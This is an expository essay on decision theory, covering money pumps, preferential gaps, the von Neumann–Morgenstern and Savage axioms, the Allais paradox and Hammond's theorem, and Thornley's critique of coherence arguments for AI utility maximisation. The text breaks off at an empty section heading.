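# Utility functions and shared decision structures: what makes an agent's choices coherent

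## Preferences, utility functions and two ways for choices to fit together

Decision theory is the study of the reasoning behind choices. Its normative branch concerns the conditions that an agent's preferences and beliefs should meet, whatever the agent wants. An agent here is anything that can weigh options and act on the result. The orthodox account is expected utility theory. Its central rule, as summarized in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), is to prefer, under uncertainty, the option with the greatest expected value by the agent's own assessment. Some AI safety researchers have drawn a further claim from the theory, that an agent whose choices fit together across many situations must behave as though it had a utility function, which represents its preferences by assigning numbers to outcomes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, considers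 such arguments a moderately important part of the basic case for existential risk from AI, and thinks they fail.

A person's choices can fail to fit together even when none of them is an obvious mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives an example, adapted from the philosopher Joseph Raz. A woman can become a lawyer or a clarinettist. Neither career seems better to her, and she chooses music. Some years later she is offered a legal career slightly worse than the one she turned down. She still cannot rank law against music, so her preferences give her no reason to refuse, and she accepts. She is now a lawyer on worse terms than she could have had at the start.

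### Three senses of coherence

In one sense, an agent's choices are coherent if they reveal a single ranking. This means the options can be ordered from better to worse so that the agent always picks one that no available alternative outranks. Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's stock example of failure, a traveller who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. No ranking of the three cities fits those preferences. The ranking also has to stay the same over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes a person who always plans to save for retirement but, whenever the moment to save arrives, prefers one more small indulgence. Her preferences may be orderly on any given day, but the ranking she plans by differs from the one she acts on.

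A second meaning is that the choices, taken together, serve the agent's concerns, and no other course open to the agent would have been at least as good in every case and better in some. When such an alternative exists, decision theorists call the agent's course of action a dominated strategy. The traveller who pays for three taxi rides and ends up back in San Jose has followed a dominated strategy, and so has the clarinettist who ends up with the poorer of two legal careers.

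Choices may also fit together because a single thing in the agent produces all of them. This alone guarantees very little. A person who accepts every offer follows one rule consistently, but will keep swapping what they have for something worse as long as someone offers the trade.

Few people defend waste, but they disagree about how an agent avoids it. According to Arbital, if nobody can see an agent's behaviour as fitting some consistent global ordering, "the agent must be executing dominated strategies". The alternative view is that an agent can avoid waste without a ranking if its choices come from the right kind of source. If the clarinettist had resolved in her first week as a musician to turn down law for good, she would have avoided the loss without ever settling which career was better. In *Pick the sugar*, Bradley argues more generally that an agent can leave some options unranked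 and still choose rationally over a sequence of decisions.

### Preference orderings and gaps

Definitions of preference usually start with weak preference, which means that the agent finds X at least as preferable as Y. The agent is indifferent if it also finds Y at least as preferable as X, and strictly prefers X if it doesn't. A preference ordering is the resulting ranking of options, with ties allowed, and it must be transitive and complete. Transitivity, which Omohundro's traveller violates, requires that if X is at least as preferable as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as preferable as Z. Completeness, which the clarinettist violates, requires that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

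On the view that preferences merely represent choices, which is popular among economists, completeness is more or less automatic, since an agent facing two options has to do something. Thornley objects that an agent can lack a strict preference in two ways. It can be indifferent, or it can have a preferential gap, where it finds neither option at least as preferable as the other. A single choice between the two options cannot show which is the case.

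A small improvement to one option can show whether an agent is indifferent between two options or has a gap in its preferences. An agent that is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer one of them once it holds eleven. But an agent choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have no preference after a dollar is added to the egg. If the egg and album had been exactly equal to the agent, the extra dollar would have decided the choice, because whatever is better than one of two equal things is also better than the other. An agent that still has no preference therefore has a gap. Raz's judgement about the two careers has the same form, since a slightly better legal career would still not be better than the musical one.

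The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the Small Improvement Argument, though R. Duncan Luce published a version for preferences in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Some critics suspect that one option really is better, or the two really are equal, and that people don't know enough to tell. Others attribute the apparent gap to vagueness. "Better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does, so it may be indeterminate whether one option is better than, worse than or equal to the other. Chang herself thinks that such options are related in a fourth way, which she calls being on a par. These disputes are mostly about the value of options such as careers and wedding albums, and they do not show that agents lack gaps in their preferences. Even philosophers who disagree about value widely accept that people often treat very different options as neither better nor worse nor equal, if only because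 finding a common measure would be too much work.

A decision tree, a diagram of successive choices and chance events leading to outcomes, is the easiest way to see how a gap can leave an agent worse off. Here L is the first legal career, L− is the slightly worse one, and M is music. At the first choice point, she can take L or begin M. If she begins M, she can then stay with it or switch to L−. A policy fixes an action for every situation the agent might face, so two choice points with two actions each give four policies. Two of them begin with L and differ only in what she would do at the second choice point, which she never reaches. Of the other two, one ends in M and the other in L−. The policy that ends in L− is dominated, since she could have had L.

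By the second choice point, L is no longer available. If she considers only the outcomes still possible, she finds a gap between M and L− and has no reason to avoid L−. In John Broome's starker version of the problem, Abraham cannot weigh obeying God against saving Isaac. He sets out for the mountain, then turns back at its foot. He has saved his son but lost trust that he would have kept by staying home.

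No single ranking could have led the clarinettist to L−. Taking music first fits a ranking only if it places M at least as high as L, and switching later fits only if it places L− at least as high as M. Such a ranking would place L− at least as high as L, but she thinks L− is worse. This is a point in favour of the standard view, because filling her gap in any way, and keeping it filled that way, would have prevented her from ending up with L−. It also lends some appeal to the compromise, accepted by most decision theorists following Richard Jeffrey, that preferences may have gaps provided the agent could fill them without breaking any other requirement of rationality. Her preferences easily meet that condition, yet she still ended up with L−, so being able to complete one's preferences does not protect an agent that never does so and has nothing else to make its choices fit together.

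### Ordinal and cardinal utility

A utility function represents a preference ordering with numbers. An ordinal utility function, the undemanding kind, gives preferred options higher numbers and equally preferred options the same number, and nothing else about the numbers matters. For a finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the preferences are complete and transitive. Preferences are incomplete if, for example, someone prefers neither a legal career nor a musical one, but doesn't find them equally preferable either. An ordinal function can't represent this gap. Unequal numbers would rank one career above the other, and if law and music had the same number, a better legal career, which needs a higher number than law, would also rank above music.

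Ordinal numbers only rank options, so their averages can't be used to compare gambles. Suppose one gamble gives an even chance of two options numbered 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of options numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But replacing the 5 with a 10 keeps the ranking of the four options the same and raises the second gamble's average to 5, so the second now looks better.

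To compare gambles one needs cardinal utility, in which the distances between the numbers carry information too. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, worked out how to get those distances from an agent's attitude to lotteries, a lottery being a probability distribution over outcomes. Suppose a musician looking for work ranks a seat in an orchestra (A) above a teaching post (B), and teaching above no work at all (C). Give A the utility 1 and C the utility 0. Then offer a choice between B for certain and a lottery with probability *p* of A and otherwise C, and vary *p*. If *p* is close to 1 the musician takes the lottery, and if it is close to 0, the teaching post. Say the point of indifference is at 60%. Then

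u(B) = 0.6 × u(A) + 0.4 × u(C) = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

We can use that number to predict how the musician will choose between gambles they have never faced. Suppose one gamble offers an even chance of teaching or no work, and another offers a 35% chance of the orchestra and a 65% chance of no work. The first has expected utility 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the second 0.35, so the musician should take the second. This prediction assumes that the musician still values a teaching post the same as the 60–40 lottery when the post is only one part of a larger gamble. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions on preferences under which calculations like this always work. An expected utility maximiser is an agent whose choices can be described as picking the option with the highest probability-weighted average utility. The claim about coherent agents concerns this cardinal kind of utility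 function.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives the three outcomes scores of 5, 3.4 and 1, which represent the same preferences over lotteries. B still lies three fifths of the way from C to A. So two musicians with identical numbers may feel quite differently about their prospects. One may have always dreamed of joining the orchestra, while the other sees it only as the best of three bad options. Without further assumptions, nobody can compare their utilities.

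A utility of 0.6 for teaching also doesn't mean that teaching is 60% as satisfying as playing in the orchestra. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* attributes much bad reasoning to this confusion. A musician who dreads unemployment may refuse to give up a safe teaching post for less than an 80% chance of the orchestra. Then u(B) is 0.8, even if this musician likes teaching no more than the one whose u(B) is 0.6. Cardinal utility reflects attitudes to risk as well as liking, so we can't justify maximising expected utility by saying that it averages how good the possible outcomes would feel. A good argument has to start from conditions on preferences.

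### Description and mechanism

Suppose the musician's choices over hundreds of lotteries all fit the numbers 1, 0.6 and 0. A good enough record of choices could settle whether a utility function *describes* an agent. It is a much stronger claim that the agent *contains* a utility function and computes with it, and we would have to look inside the agent to settle that.

Either can hold without the other. A clerk who grants loans from a printed table may choose exactly as an expected utility maximiser would without computing anything, if whoever drew up the table calculated it correctly. A chess program may contain an explicit scoring function but search so few moves ahead that it regularly misses the move that is best by that function.

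Decision theorists have long disagreed about how to interpret their theory. Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts a mentalistic reading, on which utilities are psychologically real, with a behaviouristic one, on which they merely represent an agent's preferences. Philosophers mostly favour the mentalistic reading because they want preferences to explain choices, not just restate them. Thoma (2021), in *Folk psychology and the interpretation of decision theory*, argues instead that even people who want to explain behaviour by beliefs and desires should read the preferences in decision-theoretic models as patterns of choice, as economists do.

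Writers on AI use both readings. *Ground of Agency/Mindness* presents the orthodox picture of an idealised agent as a bundle of probabilistic beliefs, a utility function and a policy for acting on them, which sounds like a list of components. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky makes a more guarded claim about how a particular observer can describe an agent. If a machine far more intelligent than people goes in circles somewhere because avoiding the circle is too hard to compute, people will not spot the circle either, so it may make sense for them to treat the machine "as if it has some coherent preference ordering".

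Choices alone can support only the weaker claim, that a utility function describes the agent's behaviour. Utilities of 1, 0.6 and 0 fit the musician's choices exactly as well as 5, 3.4 and 1, so even if the musician had such numbers inside, an observer could not tell from the choices which ones they were. The distinction also narrows the disagreement about coherence. An agent whose choices come from a common mechanism may well be describable by a utility function too, so the two views conflict only over agents whose choices waste nothing yet fit no utility function.

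On the standard view, choices that fit together across situations amount to maximising one utility function, whatever produces them. Critics think a shared structure can make choices fit together without one. The structures they propose are a rule about options the agent has already turned down, a committee's procedure, a plan, a single policy for every situation, and a computation that many decisions have in common.

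## The argument that coherent agents must have utility functions

The standard argument combines theorems with examples of agents losing things they want. Several theorems show that if an agent's preferences meet certain conditions, we can describe the agent as maximising expected utility. Thornley points out in *There are no coherence theorems* that these theorems do not mention dominated strategies. Defenders of the argument therefore also need to show that an agent whose preferences break one of the conditions will in some situation needlessly give up something it wants.

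### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The best-known theorem is the one von Neumann and Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns an agent's preferences over lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The agent must have preferences over every mixture of these lotteries, and must treat a lottery whose prizes are further lotteries as the same thing as a simple lottery with the same overall odds. Two of the theorem's four axioms are completeness and transitivity, which must now hold for lotteries. If ApC stands for a lottery that gives A with probability *p* and C otherwise, the other two are these:

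- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, then for some *p* the agent is indifferent between B and ApC.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers ApC to BpC, for every C and every *p* above 0 and below 1.

An agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. This function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

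Completeness and transitivity place all the lotteries in a single order without gaps or loops. Continuity allows numbers to be assigned to them, because it guarantees that there is some probability, such as 60%, at which the musician who wants an orchestra seat is indifferent between a teaching post and a gamble on the orchestra. Some people reject this axiom because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some small risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped.

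Independence justifies calculating with the numbers. Together with the other axioms, it lets us replace the teaching post with the 60% gamble even when the post is only one prize in a larger lottery. An even chance of teaching or no work then becomes a 30% chance of the orchestra and otherwise no work. The proof of the theorem uses the same substitutions to turn any lottery, over any number of outcomes, into a chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst, and the chance of the best outcome is the lottery's expected utility.

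Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, but a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit has only her own opinion of the weather. Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) removed this limitation by replacing lotteries with acts, which assign an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage imposed axioms on preferences among acts. One is a counterpart of independence called the sure-thing principle, which lets an agent comparing two acts ignore the states where they have the same outcome. From preferences that satisfy the axioms, one can recover both a utility function and a unique set of probabilities. The basic idea is that someone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails must think heads more likely. But Savage needed the agent to have preferences among all conceivable acts, including some that nobody could perform, such as one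 that leads to a wet walk whether or not it rains.

Yudkowsky gives a more direct reason to want probabilities that obey the usual rules. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, he imagines someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. This person is then offered a trade in which they give up one apple now and get 0.8 apples if the coin lands heads and 0.8 apples if it lands tails. They value the offer at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so they accept it and end up with 0.8 apples however the coin lands. Thornley replies that such arguments constrain only an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. To constrain preferences, the standard view needs arguments about each axiom.

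### A price for going in circles

The argument against cyclic preferences is the oldest and simplest. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson illustrates it with a story in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). In 1955, a university has offered an academic a full professorship at $5,000 a year. She would prefer an assistant professorship at $6,000, because it pays so much more. She would prefer an associate professorship at $5,500 to that, because it carries more prestige for only a little less money. But she prefers the full professorship to the associate one, for the same reason. The dean lets her swap contracts for a $20 bribe each time. She pays to move from full to assistant professor, then to associate professor, and then back to full professor. She has lost $60 and holds the contract she started with, and the dean is willing to repeat the swaps.

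This is a money pump, a series of offers, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off by its own preferences. The example has a well-known flaw. The academic loses $60 only because she treats each offer as if it were the last. If she knows the dean will make exactly three offers, she can reason backwards from the third, when she would pay to become a full professor again. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her a full professor who has paid for the swaps, and she prefers to remain an assistant professor. So she accepts the first swap, refuses the second, and ends up with a contract she prefers to her original one, even after paying for it.

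With a different series of offers, the academic loses money even though she plans ahead. She again holds the full professorship. The dean first offers to end the talks and leave her contract unchanged if she pays $20. If she refuses, he will offer the associate professorship for free, and if she refuses that too, the assistant professorship, also for free. Accepting any offer ends the talks. She works out that she would accept the last offer, since she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one. At the middle offer she would therefore be choosing between the associate and assistant professorships, and would take the associate. So her choice now is between being an associate professor and being a full professor with $20 less. She prefers the latter and pays, although she could have kept the same job for free by refusing every offer.

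She knew the whole plan in advance, so no outsider tricked her, and she didn't reason badly at any stage, given her preferences. Gustafsson concludes that the cycle in her preferences is at fault. With a longer series of offers, and preferences that small bonuses don't change, she would pay more than a million dollars to keep what she had. The argument assumes that she always chooses by considering only what can still happen. She could save her $20 by resolving to turn down everything, but then at the last offer she would have to refuse an assistant professorship she prefers.

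### Lives, dollars and fruit

Avoiding circular preferences gives an agent only a ranking of its options. Yudkowsky's hospital example shows how a series of decisions can imply numerical values even when the person making them never thinks in numbers.

Robert runs a hospital with a budget of $100 million and wants only to save as many lives as possible. A liver transplant for a five-year-old called Johnny would cost $1 million and save one life. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives. Suppose Robert pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines. He is spending $1 million per life on the transplant while refusing to spend about $33,000 per life on dialysis. If he bought the machines instead, he would save 30 people rather than one for the same money.

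The same thing can happen whenever he accepts an option with a higher price per life than one he rejects. To rule this out, he must fund every option below some price per life and none above it. He then acts as though a life were worth a certain amount, such as $500,000. Many people will find this heartless. In an experiment published in 2000, most participants were angry at a hospital administrator for even weighing a child's transplant against other uses of the money. But an administrator who refuses to compare the options will usually let more people die.

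The argument has limits, most of which Yudkowsky states himself. The result does not hold exactly when options are large and indivisible. With $4 million left, Robert may be right to spend it saving eight lives, even though a $5 million option would save fifteen at a lower cost per life. Many prices per life may also fit his decisions. If he funds every option up to $500,000 a life and none over $600,000, and there are none in between, then $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. He may never have had a price in mind, and may just have moved money around until he could find no way to save more people.

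The price also depends on Robert's circumstances. With a larger budget, he would work further down the list and pay more for each additional life, though his values would be the same. His decisions are consistent because he makes them all for one purpose and from one budget.

A harder case arises when there is no single thing to count. Robert might value a child's life more than an elderly person's, so the total number of lives would no longer measure his success. Yudkowsky gives the example of Alice, who has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She now has five apples and one orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She gave four apples for each orange she got, but got only two apples for the first orange she gave up and three for the second. No single exchange rate is consistent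 with all three trades, and she loses however much she likes either fruit, as long as she prefers more apples to fewer.

So if the options are small enough, someone who doesn't waste anything will trade at consistent rates. These rates let us assign each fruit, or each kind of patient, a number on a common scale. But the example involves no uncertainty. To get from exchange rates to expected utility, we still need to know why a gamble should be worth the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, and that depends on the independence axiom.

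### The Allais choices

Independence is the most disputed of the four axioms, largely because of an example the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Imagine drawing one of a hundred numbered tickets. The prizes in four gambles are as follows.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Gamble 2 | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
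| Gamble 3 | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Gamble 4 | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the sure million when offered Gamble 1 or Gamble 2. Many of them then choose the chance at five million when offered Gamble 3 or Gamble 4, because they will probably win nothing either way and a 10% chance feels much like an 11% chance.

No utility function fits both answers. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, one million and five million dollars. Preferring Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 means that

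u(1) > 0.89 × u(1) + 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

Subtracting 0.89 × u(1) from both sides gives

0.11 × u(1) > 0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0).

Preferring Gamble 4 to Gamble 3 means that

0.10 × u(5) + 0.90 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1) + 0.89 × u(0),

and subtracting 0.89 × u(0) gives

0.10 × u(5) + 0.01 × u(0) > 0.11 × u(1),

which is the reverse of what we had before. The contradiction doesn't depend on the values of the three utilities, so it is no help to say that a fifth million matters less than a first. The table shows where the trouble comes from. Within each pair, the two gambles have the same prize on tickets 12 to 100. Without that column, Gamble 1 is identical to Gamble 3, and Gamble 2 to Gamble 4.

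So far this shows only that the usual answers don't fit expected utility theory, and someone who likes those answers may conclude that the theory is wrong. A stronger criticism of the answers is that they can cost money. *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory* (Gustafsson 2020) develops an argument from Howard Raiffa against the Allais preferences. If a fair coin lands heads, someone with these preferences can have Gamble 2 for free or Gamble 1 for a dollar. If it lands tails, they can have Gamble 3 for free or Gamble 4 for a dollar. A dollar is small next to these prizes, so they pay in either case.

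By paying, the chooser gets one million dollars after heads and a 10% chance of five million after tails. Before the toss, this is a 50% chance of one million, a 5% chance of five million and a 45% chance of nothing. The free gambles give the same overall odds, with a 0.5 × 0.89 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 50% chance of one million, a 0.5 × 0.10 = 5% chance of five million and a 45% chance of nothing. So whichever way the coin fell, the chooser has paid a dollar for chances they could have had for free.

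A defender of Allais can reply that the table leaves out regret. Winning nothing after turning down a sure million is worse than winning nothing in a gamble one expected to lose. If we record these as different outcomes, the usual answers fit a utility function, and the dollar buys some protection from regret. Some redescription of this kind is clearly legitimate. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a mother with one treat and two children, who would rather toss a coin than give it to either child. She cares about fairness, so her preference isn't irrational, and a description of the outcomes that leaves fairness out is incomplete.

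However, if any difference between outcomes can count, some utility function fits any behaviour, and the claim that coherent agents have one becomes empty. The academic with the three contracts, for example, could say that she dislikes being a full professor who missed a chance to be an assistant professor. Gustafsson avoids this by treating two outcomes as different only when it is rational to care about the difference. But then we can't judge whether someone is coherent from her preferences alone, because we also need a view about which concerns are reasonable. Yudkowsky accepts that a person may value a feeling of certainty, but doubts that a minute of it is worth much when millions of dollars or human lives are at stake.

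### Hammond's theorem

The most general argument for independence comes from the economist Peter Hammond. Earlier theorems started from axioms about preference, but Hammond derived the axioms from behaviour in decision trees in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988).

*Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics* (Hammond, 1992) starts with a rule that specifies which options are acceptable at each choice point of a decision tree. The rule may approve several options, but it must approve at least one. Hammond assumes that the rule covers all logically possible finite trees, that what it approves at a choice point depends only on the part of the tree still ahead, and that only consequences matter. The last premise means that if two trees offer the same possible consequences, the rule must lead to the same ones in both, however the choices are arranged. These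 premises imply that the agent's behaviour reveals a complete and transitive ordering that satisfies independence. If small changes in probability also never make an acceptable option suddenly unacceptable, the agent maximises expected utility.

Suppose the academic with cyclic preferences picks the full professorship from a list of her three contracts. Now suppose she faces the same contracts in a tree, where she can either take the associate professorship or go on to a choice between full and assistant. If she goes on, she will choose assistant, so she can never end up as a full professor, although the consequences on offer are the same. Whichever contract she picks from the list, some arrangement of the choices excludes it, so she can't satisfy Hammond's premises. The clarinettist who switched to a poorer legal career also fails to satisfy them, because she would never have chosen that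 career from a list of all three.

Independence follows in much the same way. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and faces a decision tree in which chance leads to C with probability 1 − *p*, and otherwise to a choice between A and B. If the agent reaches the choice, C is no longer possible, so it picks A, just as it would if C had never been possible. Before the chance event, the tree offers the same consequences as a direct choice between the lotteries ApC and BpC, so the agent must choose ApC in the direct choice too.

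An agent that violates independence will want one thing before the chance event and another afterwards. Hammond notes that such an agent may abandon its plans "even though nothing unforeseen has happened in the meantime". A money pump can exploit this. Suppose someone has the Allais preferences and would also choose a sure million over a 10-in-11 chance of five million, as most people do in similar experiments. They draw one of 100 tickets. Tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing, and tickets 1 to 11 let them choose between the sure million and the 10-in-11 gamble. Before the draw, they prefer the plan to gamble, which gives them a 10% chance of five million, to the plan to take the million, which gives them an 11% chance of one million. But if they draw one of the first eleven tickets, they will prefer the million.

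In Yudkowsky's version of this pump, the chooser pays a penny before the draw to set a switch to the gamble, then another penny after the draw to set it back. As with the dean's first series of offers, foresight prevents the loss, because a chooser who expects to switch back has no reason to pay the first penny.

Gustafsson describes a money pump that works on people with foresight. Before the draw, a seller offers to lock in the gamble for a dollar. If the chooser declines, they can still choose after the draw, but they know they would then take the sure million. Declining therefore amounts to accepting an 11% chance of one million. They prefer a 10% chance of five million, even after paying the dollar, so they accept the offer. Yet they could have declined and taken the gamble anyway, which would have left them a dollar better off whatever ticket they drew and however the gamble turned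 out.

The chooser here is like someone who pays to have the biscuits locked away because they would otherwise eat them. Paying is sensible for them, but someone whose preferences stayed the same before and after the draw would have no need to. An expected utility maximiser's preferences do stay the same. Learning that tickets 12 to 100 have been ruled out removes the same amount of expected utility from both plans, so the better plan is still better after the draw.

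These pumps establish only part of the axiom, because they apply only to an agent whose preference reverses, so that it prefers A to B but BpC to ApC. The axiom also excludes agents that prefer A to B but become indifferent once C is mixed in. Gustafsson describes an odd theory with preferences like this. Outcomes are good, neutral or "cancelling", and a lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the result is negative. A good outcome is therefore better than a neutral one, but if each is mixed half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. The theory satisfies completeness, transitivity and continuity, and never produces a reversal, yet it isn't a form of expected utility theory.

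Suppose an agent prefers A to B but is indifferent between ApC and BpC. To exclude this case, we need the further principle that improving one possible prize in a lottery, while leaving the rest alone, always makes the lottery better. Now make A slightly worse, so that the agent still prefers it to B. By the principle, the mixture containing the worsened A is worse than ApC, and therefore worse than BpC. The agent then prefers the worsened A to B but prefers BpC to the mixture containing the worsened A, and this reversal makes the pump work. The extra principle is hard to deny, but the full argument also relies on transitivity and completeness. An agent that leaves some options unranked can therefore escape part of the case for independence, as well as the case for a single ranking.

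Continuity has weaker support than the other three axioms. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents its pumps for those three as compelling, but offers only something close to a pump for continuity. However, continuity also matters less. Without it, an agent might treat some outcomes as infinitely more important than others, but its preferences could still be complete, transitive and independent.

Critics have mostly attacked Hammond's premise that choice depends only on what lies ahead. The essay *On The Independence Axiom* accepts his reasoning as the best argument for independence, but replies that someone who keeps to a plan made before the draw can violate the axiom without losing anything. The AI researcher Scott Garrabrant raises a related objection about agents that choose one policy in advance for every situation. Both replies show that an agent can avoid waste in another way if it is sometimes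 willing to act against the preference it would form by looking only at what is still possible, though neither shows a mistake in the theorem.

### Ties between better and worse acts

Yudkowsky admits that his examples are not proofs. His confidence comes from the number of theorems that reach the same conclusion, which he compares to "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure". He considers the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem the most important. Roughly, it shows that any rule for acting on observations either matches the rule that someone with probabilities and a utility function would follow, or does worse than such a rule.

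All these arguments aim to show that an agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will sometimes suffer an avoidable loss. To recommend expected utility as a protection against loss, we also need the converse, that an agent that does maximise it never will. This is easy to check for lotteries with finitely many outcomes. If we improve an outcome with positive probability, the expected utility goes up by that probability times the gain in utility, so a better lottery always gets a higher score.

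The converse can fail in Savage's theory, where an agent can maximize expected utility and still choose a dominated act. Jingni Yang and Shuo Li proved this in 2026, and Li explains the result in *Savage's Axioms Make Dominated Acts EU Maxima*. If an agent's preferences satisfy Savage's axioms, there are usually two acts between which the agent is indifferent, even though one is at least as good as the other in every state and strictly better throughout an event of positive probability.

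The cause is that Savage's axioms guarantee only that when we split an event into finitely many separate pieces, the probabilities of the pieces add up to the probability of the whole. Ordinarily, this also holds for infinitely many pieces that we can list one by one, a condition called countable additivity. *On rereading Savage* (2021) recounts that Savage deliberately left this condition out because he knew of no argument for it. His axioms also imply that any event with positive probability can be divided into smaller ones, for instance into two halves. A single state can't be divided, so every state has probability zero.

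Suppose the states are the positive whole numbers, and one is drawn so that each has probability zero. One act pays $100 whatever the number. The other pays $100 plus a bonus of 1/*n* dollars if the number is *n*, so it pays $101 for 1 and $100.50 for 2. The second act is better in every state. But the numbers from 1 to 1,000 together have probability zero, since there are finitely many of them, so the bonus is less than a tenth of a cent with probability one. By the same reasoning, for any positive amount, the bonus is less than that amount with probability one. If utility doesn't jump at $100, the bonus therefore adds nothing to expected utility.

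Peter Wakker and Maxwell Stinchcombe had found related failures in the 1990s. The new result is a proof that every set of preferences satisfying Savage's axioms has this defect when the set of states is countably infinite, like the whole numbers. For larger infinities, the proof needs an additional assumption from set theory, the axiom of constructibility, which is the reason for the "usually".

The result refutes a simple version of the standard defence, which holds that an agent who satisfies Savage's axioms will never make dominated choices. Guaranteeing this requires another premise. *Savage Without Monotonicity*, a 2026 conference paper about the same construction, lists several premises that would block the construction. One is countable additivity, which the mathematician Cesáreo Villegas showed how to add in 1964. But adding it means that some sets of states no longer have a probability,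 so the agent no longer has preferences among all conceivable acts. Li thinks this is a real loss for a theory of general intelligence, since a fully general agent should be able to evaluate anything.

The result is much weaker as a warning about actual losses. The agent is indifferent between the two acts, so it need not take the worse one, and it could break such ties by always taking the act that is better state by state. Li stresses that the example is not a money pump, and treats the possibility of exploiting a real AI system this way as speculation. The construction also requires an act with infinitely many outcomes, whose advantages shrink towards zero. With finitely many outcomes, a strict improvement across an event of positive probability always raises expected utility, even in Savage's theory. The professor's contracts, Robert's budget and Allais's tickets all involve finitely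 many outcomes, so the result does not affect the arguments built on them.

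## Agents that leave some options unranked

The standard argument depends on completeness more than on any other axiom. An agent with preferential gaps has no utility function, and the pumps for transitivity and independence in *Money-Pump Arguments* assume that the agent has no gaps. Gustafsson had already pointed out this dependence in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016). The money pump for transitivity fails if people may rationally have gaps, but it works if their preferences are merely indeterminate, so that it is unsettled which option they prefer. Defenders of the standard view therefore need a separate argument against gaps, and Thornley thinks they have no good one.

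### The missing theorem

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley criticises an argument with two premises. The first is that certain theorems show that an agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. The second is that sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow such strategies. If both are true, we will be able to represent those systems as expected utility maximisers.

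Thornley found that none of the theorems AI safety writers cite supports the first premise. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Savage, and of Bolker and Jeffrey all start from axioms about preference. Cox's theorem concerns only degrees of belief. Wald's complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete and transitive. Thornley traces the mistake to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, who assumed that preferences without cycles must put all the options in a single order. That assumption fails for someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against a lost wedding album, because their preferences have no cycle but leave those two options unranked.

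Some critics replied that Thornley defines "coherence theorem" too narrowly, since every theorem has assumptions and a plain English summary can't list them all. One critic gave the example of a small theorem. Suppose that for any two states of the world, an agent has a price it would pay to move from the first to the second. If it would pay to go from X to Y and from Y to Z, and would then return to X for free, anyone could profit by taking it through the cycle repeatedly. So an agent that nobody can exploit must demand payment for the last step. Thornley accepted the proof but noted that it rules out only cycles. The proof also assumes completeness, as the critic acknowledged, because an agent with a price for every move can rank any two states.

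Other critics preferred a looser definition from Yudkowsky, which counts any theorem as a coherence theorem if it links avoiding some kind of self-defeating behaviour to some kind of consistency. Thornley doesn't mind what people call these theorems, as long as nobody cites them to show that agents must have utility functions. By the end of the debate, he and his main critic agreed about the mathematics. The critic saw completeness as one of the assumptions an informal summary can leave out, while Thornley saw it as the point in dispute.

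*Let’s look for coherence theorems* states a precise version of the missing theorem and shows that it is false. In its counterexample, a player faces a hidden whole number. She can decline to play, or she can name a number. She loses if she names the hidden number and wins if she names any other. Declining is not dominated, because any number she might name could be the hidden one. But no probabilities and utilities make declining the best choice. Suppose that, compared with declining, losing costs her *a* units of utility and winning gains her *b*. If a number has probability *p* of being the hidden one, naming it changes her expected utility by

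(1 − *p*) × *b* − *p* × *a* = *b* − *p* × (*a* + *b*).

There are infinitely many numbers, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so some number has a probability below *b*/(*a* + *b*). Naming that number is better than declining.

One reader objected that it seems wrong to refuse every good bet just because one might lose. The author replied that the theorem was meant to prove that there are odds, so it couldn't assume them. The example does depend on there being infinitely many numbers. With only ten, declining would be right for a player who thinks them equally likely and minds losing more than nine times as much as she likes winning. The player in the example ranks all three outcomes, so avoiding dominated strategies can demand less than maximising expected utility even when the agent ranks every outcome.

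### Trading an egg for an album

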